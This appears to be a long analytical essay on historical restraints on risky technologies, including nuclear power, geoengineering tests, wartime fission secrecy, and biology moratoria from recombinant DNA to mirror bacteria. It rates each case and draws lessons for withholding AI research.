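Protesters may deserve less credit or blame for Germany's nuclear phase-out than they usually get. Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the probability of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. On that estimate, the decision owed more to Fukushima, electoral arithmetic and a Green Party that had been in parliament for decades.

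Restraint of this kind can be reversed, but reversal has been slow. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and later restarted some of them. Italy closed its last plants by 1990, following a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster. A government elected in 2008 planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011. American companies have lately shown interest in smaller, newer designs. *The axis of US decline*, a commentary sympathetic to nuclear power, reports that the chemical company Dow and the reactor developer X-energy have cleared an environmental review for four reactors in Texas. Given the experience of the 1970s, it seems premature to call this a revival before plants are finished.

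### Geoengineering and the missing experiments

Utilities had built dozens of reactors before opposition to nuclear power became strong, whereas solar geoengineering met resistance before anyone had a working system. Its best-known form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. AI Impacts estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the benefit it expects by mid-century. A single large country could afford it and might gain around $10 billion a year.

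The particles could also damage the ozone layer, shift rainfall and reduce the output of solar panels, and a world that relied on the particles might be unable to stop using them. Heninger judges these risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming. He may be right, but he also says geoengineering has not been used because nobody has done enough research to know its risks.

Solar geoengineering research met resistance early. Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. But computer models and laboratory work have limits, and scientists who wanted to test equipment or release particles outdoors met organised opposition.

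The British solar geoengineering project SPICE postponed its outdoor test in September 2011, partly because it expected environmental groups to object. More than 50 organisations signed a letter against the test, and the team cancelled it in April 2012. The project's lead scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest, since several engineers had applied for a patent on a balloon.

Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) came under more direct pressure. Researchers announced it in 2017, with money from billionaires and private foundations. In 2021 they planned a trial flight over northern Sweden that would release no particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter demanding that Harvard cancel the project. They warned of catastrophic risks and of a "moral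 hazard", meaning that governments might cut emissions less if they expected a technical remedy. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. The team had made no further attempt by October 2023.

Harrison estimates that public pressure raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx and by 10 to 30 for SPICE. He gives SCoPEx the higher figure mainly because the decision to cancel came so soon after the letter. These are rough judgements based on two to four hours of work per case. Harrison had also taken part in protests against AI, and he asked readers to correct him.

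Opponents can hold back solar geoengineering by stopping individual outdoor experiments, even a single balloon flight. Large countries seem unwilling to deploy the technology without such experiments to measure how well it works and what harm it does. Governments rarely fund them, because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering and the UN's climate panel does not recommend testing it. Private donors fund a few, and campaigners concentrate on those. The resulting lack of evidence then becomes an argument against both deployment and further experiments.

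Public opposition works best against institutions that care about their reputation. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons in Mexico and began to sell "cooling" as a form of carbon credit. Each balloon carried less than 10 grams of sulphur, while an airliner emits about 100 grams a minute. Mexico responded with a ban in January 2023. An independent researcher in Britain had already made two secret releases with equipment worth less than $1,000. Opposition thus stopped the careful experimenters at SCoPEx but not these two efforts, which collected none of the atmospheric measurements SCoPEx was meant to provide.

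### How the two cases rate

American regulation of nuclear power has lasted for more than four decades and covered every utility in the country, but its worldwide coverage was poor because it had no authority over France, South Korea or China. Leakage is negligible, since nobody can build a power station in secret, although countries that reject reactors can import electricity from neighbours that have them. Regulation delayed nuclear power, but the delay is hard to measure. The official forecast of 55.8% by 2000 is not a usable baseline, because it assumed demand that never came. Some American plants would probably have opened decades earlier under a steadier regulator, which makes the case a moderate success as restraint. Germany's exit had the same national reach and was also a moderate success, though it removed a technology already in use and caused deaths.

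Public opposition has been a moderate restraint on geoengineering experiments and a weak one on deployment. Informal pressure reached the universities best able to run experiments, but it bound no government. It held for more than a decade after SPICE, and the known exceptions were tiny. Opponents clearly delayed outdoor research, but nobody has shown that they delayed deployment. Governments might have waited anyway, because aerosols would act within months or a few years and the worst harms of warming still lie ahead.

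## Physicists' secrecy about nuclear fission, 1939–1942

In 1939 a few physicists proposed to continue their experiments on uranium but not publish the results, so that Nazi Germany could not use them. They wanted to restrict only publication, whereas opponents of geoengineering stopped experiments that scientists wanted to run.

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, can split uranium. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If it also released neutrons, these might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes k others on average, each initial fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth round. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is 1, as in a reactor, and grows if k is above 1. With k = 2, the eightieth round alone would split about 10²⁴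 nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

The number of neutrons released per fission limits k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, because some neutrons escape or are absorbed by other material. An average below one would have ruled out both reactors and bombs, while two or more meant that a chain reaction might work. At the start of 1939 nobody had measured the number. Few laboratories could, because they had to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many used to start the fissions. Physicists therefore had reason to keep the result secret, and for a few weeks it was possible to do so.

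### Szilard's campaign and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. When he later raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work.

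On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. Szilard suggested that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they announced in Nature that fission releases neutrons.

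The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the journal delay publication. When the French note reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons.

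At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along.

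Joliot refused in early April. His group thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the kind they had in mind, made of many tons of ordinary uranium. They thought reactors were much closer, and feared they would struggle to fund one if others published first. They also doubted that laboratories would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. A garbled American news release had convinced them that the Washington group had already announced the main discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributes the refusal to a single published letter, but Weart's evidence suggests that the French had enough reasons to refuse without it.

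Columbia gave up on secrecy and released its papers. On 22 April Nature published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, physicists and chemists sent two separate letters to government ministries, and official research began there too.

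Weart thinks Szilard almost succeeded. This seems generous, because every nuclear laboratory had already learned from the March note what to measure next. A French promise not to publish might have gained some months.

### The American review of 1940

Once war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States did not. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to impose secrecy. At its meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

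Szilard had already asked the Physical Review in February to hold back his own paper, in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. He also persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis that was in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Turner argued that in a reactor uranium-238 would turn into a new element that could sustain one. That element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication.

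On 15 June the Physical Review printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made element 93, now called neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The letter revealed the first and most essential step of the process that Turner had just agreed to keep secret. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

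The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee would clear the harmless ones, circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, and eventually publish those with their original dates. Within a few weeks the scheme covered nearly all American fission research, though Breit had no legal power to enforce it. The promise of later credit was kept. According to APS News (2024), the papers on the discovery of plutonium came out in 1946.

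An American committee could not stop physicists abroad from publishing. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had wondered whether to publish his method for calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, but did so. The historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that two Soviet physicists relied on this paper in 1941 to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. Peierls and Otto Frisch had used the same method for the secret memorandum that led to the British bomb project.

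### Did the graphite secret matter?

The strongest claim for secrecy concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. Physicists express absorption as a cross-section, the size of the target a nucleus presents to a neutron, given here in millibarns, a unit of area. The German physicist Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that carbon with a cross-section above 7.8 millibarns would be useless as a moderator.

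In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make graphite a very promising moderator for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually asked the same. The following January, Bothe and Jensen (1941) reported a test of the best German graphite in *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit*. They put the figure for carbon itself at 7.5 millibarns, plus or minus 1, and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. German researchers concentrated on heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

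*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) checks both measurements against modern data and gives good reasons for doubt. Fermi and Bothe had relied on the same inaccurate figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi's 3.0 was close to the modern value of about 3.2 for pure carbon, but probably by luck, because errors in the experiment masked the impurities in his graphite. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

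Bothe's measurement was right for the graphite he had but wrong for pure carbon, because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin a moderator. Park and colleagues put the corrected neutron absorption cross section of his graphite, impurities included, at 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite made for the first American reactor. A reactor built with the German material would have had to be impractically large.

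German scientists also discovered the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen reported it in April 1941, and a German Army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but called purer carbon practically impossible to make. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers were short of all kinds of coke. The Americans solved the problem with an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest priority in war production. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, blamed Bothe's measurement, which was easier than blaming Germany's resources and priorities.

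Fermi's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons might have prompted the Germans to look for boron some months earlier, but they would still have lacked clean coke, so secrecy probably did not hinder them much. It might have hindered the Soviet Union more. In 1940 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet bomb project, discussed carbon as a possible moderator if it absorbed few enough neutrons, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). Fermi had just measured that absorption. But the German invasion halted most Soviet fission work in June 1941, so the Soviets could have used his result for only about a year.

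### What Soviet physicists inferred from the silence

In 1940, Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without bombardment. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Soviet forces, he came across recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia, a Russian science site, recounts that he noticed the papers on nuclear topics had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He sent Kurchatov pages of calculations with a sketch of a bomb, then wrote to Stalin after getting no reply. *Georgy Flerov*, the museum's profile, says Stalin may never have seen the letter.

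Other Soviet physicists drew the same conclusion. Aidinoff and Kaiser report in *We've Been Here Before* that Kurchatov and his colleagues also noticed the drop in fission papers and pressed their government harder. The bookseller Ptak quotes a recollection that American silence about Flerov's own discovery, published in the *Physical Review*, helped convince the Soviets. But Maslov had urged military use of atomic energy in February 1941, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relying largely on foreign papers already in print.

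The missing papers probably did more to persuade physicists than to persuade Stalin. By October 1941, a Soviet spy had sent Moscow a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb. Officials did not act on it at first, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered research to resume on 28 September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived, some of it about German work. The lack of publications showed that a project existed, but the details came from spies. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence saved the Soviet project about a year. They work at the institute Kurchatov founded and may be inclined to credit its scientists over the spies.

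### The German race that was not happening

Wartime secrecy also kept the Allies from learning how little Germany was doing. After a review in February 1942, the German Army handed the uranium work to the civilian education ministry because it judged that the work would not decide the war. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg that year what he would need to build a bomb, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people.

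The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in June 1942, four months after the German Army had withdrawn from fission research. Fear of a German bomb had prompted the American effort from the start, when Szilard and his friends drafted Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. That fear persisted for years after the German Army's withdrawal. The Americans sent a mission, Alsos, to Europe to find out how far Germany had got. By late 1944 one of its leading scientists, Samuel Goudsmit, seemed convinced that there was no German nuclear weapons programme. But in March 1945 his colleague Gerard Kuiper wrote that the Allies might still lose if the Germans developed "certain high explosives" in time. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), which reproduces the letter, interprets this as a reference to a nuclear bomb. That is plausible, though the compilation also argues that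 Germany may have tested one, which few historians accept.

The Americans overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, but Szilard's scheme did not create this mistake. It hid American results rather than German ones, and Germany would have kept its war research secret anyway. Still, once both sides had stopped publishing, neither could judge the other's progress from the journals, even though the American project was huge and the German one small. Correcting the mistake might not have ended the Manhattan Project, since the United States continued it after Germany surrendered and used the bomb against Japan.

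### Withholding AI research

Aidinoff and Kaiser use the episode to argue that researchers cannot govern a powerful technology by policing themselves. They stress that Szilard's scheme was voluntary and nobody could enforce it. That explains why the scheme failed in 1939 better than it explains why almost everyone complied in 1940, when it was still voluntary. By then France was falling, and almost every American paper passed through a handful of editors. AI researchers can post their work online without an editor, so a review like Breit's would need their employers' cooperation. Companies may cooperate readily where secrecy also protects their profits.

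Secrecy of this kind restrains outsiders more than the people who practise it. Breit's committee never asked anyone to stop working on fission, and the Americans went on to build the bomb. An AI developer that withholds a method may likewise slow a rival or a criminal without slowing its own work. If the danger lies in what the leading developers might build, secrecy could make matters worse by hiding their work from outside critics. Aidinoff and Kaiser warn that official secrecy after the war cut off legitimate research and helped the government silence its critics.

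The graphite episode also suggests that lacking a research result slows a rival less than lacking a material. For AI, the closest equivalent to clean coke is compute. One disputed case is not enough to establish how far the comparison holds, and some AI methods may be harder to rediscover than carbon's absorption of neutrons. A developer that withholds a method but releases the model, even in stages, shows everyone that the method works.

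### Rating

The 1939 attempt at secrecy was a weak restraint. Most of the important laboratories outside the dictatorships agreed to it, but the French refusal was enough to end it within a month, and it produced no measurable delay.

The 1940 review was much more effective at keeping research secret. It covered nearly all American fission research and lasted as long as it was needed, until the Manhattan Project's official controls replaced it in 1942. The paper on element 93 was published just before the review took full effect, and the worst later leaks came from spies. But the review bound only Americans, so it left out the other countries able to work on a bomb. Nobody has shown that it delayed either rival, because Germany lacked the materials and the will, and the Soviet Union was fighting off an invasion. The review therefore also rates as weak, even though it kept most of the physicists'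 secrets out of print.

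## Moratoria in biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror bacteria

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked biologists worldwide to postpone certain genetic experiments. Time's *Doomsday* compared their appeal with the physicists' campaign of 1939, in which Szilard asked colleagues not to publish their results. The biologists asked for more, since they wanted the experiments themselves put off, but they met far less resistance. Biologists have since tried to hold back three other kinds of work: making dangerous viruses more transmissible, editing the genes of future children, and building bacteria from mirror-image molecules.

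### The experiments in the Berg letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different organisms. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign genes each time it divides, which biologists call cloning the genes. The bacterium may also make the proteins those genes encode.

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to clone genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. She would insert them into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971 (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread tumour genes among people. Berg could not be certain that his own staff would be safe, so he dropped the experiment.

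By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had made cloning much easier. They carried foreign genes into bacteria on plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside the cell. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they cloned DNA from a frog. Other laboratories soon asked for the plasmids. Time reports that some of them wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, so the moratorium stopped work that people meant to do.

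In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins to bacterial strains that had neither, or would combine resistance genes in ways not found in nature. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories asked colleagues only to think carefully before cloning other animal DNA. They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk. Cohen and Boyer, who had more to gain from the technique than almost anyone, signed.

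### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people attended, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen were journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Some participants objected strongly to any restrictions, but most agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions.

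*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and defined four levels. For minimal risk, ordinary good practice was enough, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. High-risk work needed airlocks, lower air pressure than outside, and a shower on the way out. Researchers could also use biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. Joining DNA from microbes that already swapped genes in nature counted as minimal risk. Cloning unidentified fragments of mammalian DNA required a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because the fragments might contain hidden viruses.

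Some experiments stayed off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. The participants wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning, when they knew least, and expected to revise all of the rules as evidence arrived.

The organisers kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The planning committee had considered Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should direct the research, but did not invite him. Critics have complained ever since that the scientists reduced a social question to a technical one. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in four days, but it left others to debate the editing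 of human embryos decades later.

### The federal guidelines and their relaxation

The new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules as soon as the conference ended. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the director issued full guidelines for NIH-supported research on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3, for each type of experiment. At EK2, for example, researchers had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

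Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none became law. The NIH guidelines therefore did not bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily. Stanford had applied for a patent on the cloning technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Cohen later argued that the university could require its industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that patents regulated anything in practice.

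The feared epidemics did not happen, and researchers learned why many were unlikely. Animal genes contain introns, interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a stray animal gene would seldom work in a bacterium. The NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used as the host in about 80% of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Many researchers who used the strain no longer had to notify the NIH.

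### How long was the delay?

Seven months passed between the Berg letter and Asilomar, and another sixteen before the federal guidelines. In December 1977, scientists at Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, announced that bacteria had made the hormone somatostatin, the first human protein produced from a cloned gene. They produced human insulin in September 1978, just over four years after the letter. Most of that time would have passed anyway. Boyer was thinking about insulin by 1974 but did not start Genentech until April 1976, after a favourable patent ruling. The Berg letter did not forbid cloning a hormone gene, so any delay to insulin came mainly from the rules that followed.

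One episode shows how those rules could set research back. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes the breach as inadvertent at first, since Ullrich had heard of the approval by telephone and did not know that certification was also required. He confirmed his success on 2 March, destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, and started again with a certified plasmid that was technically worse and less safe. The laboratory announced the result on 23 May, so the rules had delayed it by less than twelve weeks. They may have set the work back even less, because some people later suspected that the published experiment had not taken place as described.

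Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules. Its competitors wanted to clone natural human DNA, which required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. The rules were strict about natural DNA because a fragment might carry unknown viral genes. A gene assembled from chemicals could not carry anything unexpected, so in February 1977 Boyer hired chemists to build one for insulin, and ten months later the company had produced the hormone somatostatin. Arthur Riggs, one of those hired, said afterwards that the recombinant DNA controversy had changed the plan. Yi suggests that another team might have won the race to make human insulin if Asilomar had never happened.

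The restrictions probably delayed the production of human proteins by some months, and a delay of more than a year seems unlikely. They also steered the industry towards a safer method. Research on tumour viruses may have lost more time, because Berg gave up his experiment in 1971 and the rules stayed strict until late in the decade. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* concludes that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly, and that common rules later helped the field by calming the public.

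### Why scientists complied

Nobody is known to have broken the voluntary pause. Laboratories were not inspected, so a violation could have gone unnoticed, but competitors watched one another closely and would have had reason to report it.

Control of funding cannot explain why scientists complied in those first seven months, because the NIH had no rules yet to enforce. Cook-Deegan attributes compliance to fear of the hazard, and soon also to fear that a scandal would turn the public against the field. It also helped that scientists were giving up only a few experiments for less than a year, that a date was already set for discussing how to resume, and that the moratorium did not cover the most lucrative work.

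The threat of losing funding mattered more once the rules were permanent and some scientists had stopped believing in the danger. Charles Thomas of Harvard said publicly that the hazards were imaginary, but the people in his laboratory agreed that he followed the guidelines. When a document was found to be missing from the NIH's files, he lost access to his recombinant DNA grants for five months while officials investigated, and they then cleared him. After seeing that, few scientists would have risked a deliberate violation. Even so, discipline weakened as the potential rewards grew. An observer who worked in Boyer's laboratory in 1977 wrote that among the young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

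The only known deliberate breach came in 1980. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, inserted recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Although he did this abroad, his employer and funders still held him to account. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the report on his conduct to new grant applications. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken more burdensome or less flexible guidelines more often.

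### Viruses made more transmissible

Asilomar's participants had wanted to postpone cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, but by 2011 researchers were altering such pathogens. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that one of the viruses might escape or that someone else might copy the method.

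In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments with H5N1. They extended it to a year and ended it in January 2013, after several governments had set conditions for the work. But the pause covered only H5N1, began after both teams had made their viruses, and did not stop them from publishing the methods in mid-2012.

In October 2014, after a run of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily, and later exempted some of their projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when health officials adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals before funding them. It never covered other pathogens, privately funded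 work or foreign laboratories without American money.

In May 2025, the day before a stricter review policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had done so. He also ended American support for such work in China and other countries whose oversight he considered inadequate. The funding halt could not restrict laboratories that took no federal money, so he told officials to propose a way to limit privately funded work.

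Recombinant DNA researchers could relax their rules because they grew less worried with experience. Flu researchers can't settle their dispute as easily, because the absence of an accident is weak evidence about a small risk of a pandemic. That helps explain why the US government has paused the disputed research, let it resume and then paused it again.

### Children with edited genes

Changes to the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo pass to later generations. In the late 1990s Cook-Deegan found that every country that had explicitly addressed such changes restricted them. Germany made them a crime, and Britain barred its licensing authority from permitting them. The American advisory committee said only that it would not consider proposals "at present", which left it free to consider them later.

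Cook-Deegan preferred the American wording because a criminal law can forbid things its drafters never imagined. In 1995, researchers proposed a way to keep children from inheriting diseases caused by faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a few genes of their own and come only from the mother. A doctor would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Daughters would pass on the donor's mitochondria, so the German law probably made the procedure a crime, even though it involved no gene editing. Britain changed its law in 2015 to allow it.

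CRISPR, a precise and cheap tool for cutting DNA, made editing embryos practical in the 2010s. At an international summit in 2015, scientists agreed that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until they had resolved the safety questions and society broadly approved. Congress has since barred American regulators from considering any trial that would start such a pregnancy.

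In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to keep an infected father from passing on the virus. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines prohibited the work but carried no criminal penalty, so in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then made such work a specific offence in its criminal code.

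The breach showed that a small team could evade both the norm and the rules. The norm still had force, though, since scientists around the world condemned He and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment before the end of 2025. Fear of prison is only part of the reason nobody has. Editing is also risky, because it can alter the wrong stretch of DNA or change only some of an embryo's cells, and it is rarely needed, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead.

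In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members treat patients by making genetic changes that are not inherited, and a scandal over embryos could damage that business. But several American start-ups, including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that year that they would develop embryo editing. Those two promised to study safety first.

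Withholding public money gives little control over companies like these. Cook-Deegan writes that when the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, private clinics carried on with their own money. In 1988 Congress's technology advisers concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the clinics.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists began to oppose making mirror bacteria before anyone could do it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses one form of each almost exclusively. Proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Chemists already make single mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

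The same property could make a whole mirror cell dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror cell. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it either. In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause severe infections in people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create one, even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Common Dreams reports that they also urged funders not to support the work. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds while writing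 the 299-page technical report behind the warning.

The danger is disputed, partly because a mirror bacterium could use fewer nutrients than an ordinary one. The immunologist Perrin told the AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that the warning neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might work. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports that British government advisers saw arguments both ways, because reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells. Researchers can test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, but they cannot study a complete mirror bacterium without first making one. The uncertainty therefore favours waiting, especially as most of the medical benefits need only the molecules.

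A mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, according to the warning. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay supporting the warning, says it is decades away unless AI or something else speeds up biology. Two lines of legitimate research are bringing it closer. Some chemists are making larger mirror molecules, and some biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. A rule against the finished bacterium doesn't restrict either kind of work. Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes.

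Institutions have so far made few binding commitments on mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders either will not pay for attempts to create it or want the synthetic biology they support to avoid enabling it. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* found that none of the big international foundations had yet adopted a formal policy. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to create mirror life. Scientists and officials have discussed the matter at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, in Manchester and, in September 2026, in Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as first steps. NTI's *Risky Business* goes further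 and suggests that suppliers check who is buying custom reagents, synthetic enzymes and AI software for designing enzymes. These checks would also cover privately funded laboratories, which a funder's refusal would not affect.

### The four cases compared

| Restraint | Coverage | Duration | Leakage | Counterfactual delay | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Nearly every capable laboratory | Seven months, until safety rules existed | None known | Months, for experiments already planned | Strong |
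| Recombinant DNA guidelines, from 1976 | Federally funded American work, and many firms by choice | Strict for two to four years | Two known breaches | Probably under a year for human proteins | Moderate |
| Bird flu pause, 2012–13 | Leading laboratories, one virus | A year | None known | About a year, for follow-up work only | Moderate |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Federal money, three kinds of virus | Three years | Similar work remained legal elsewhere | Up to three years for the projects affected | Moderate |
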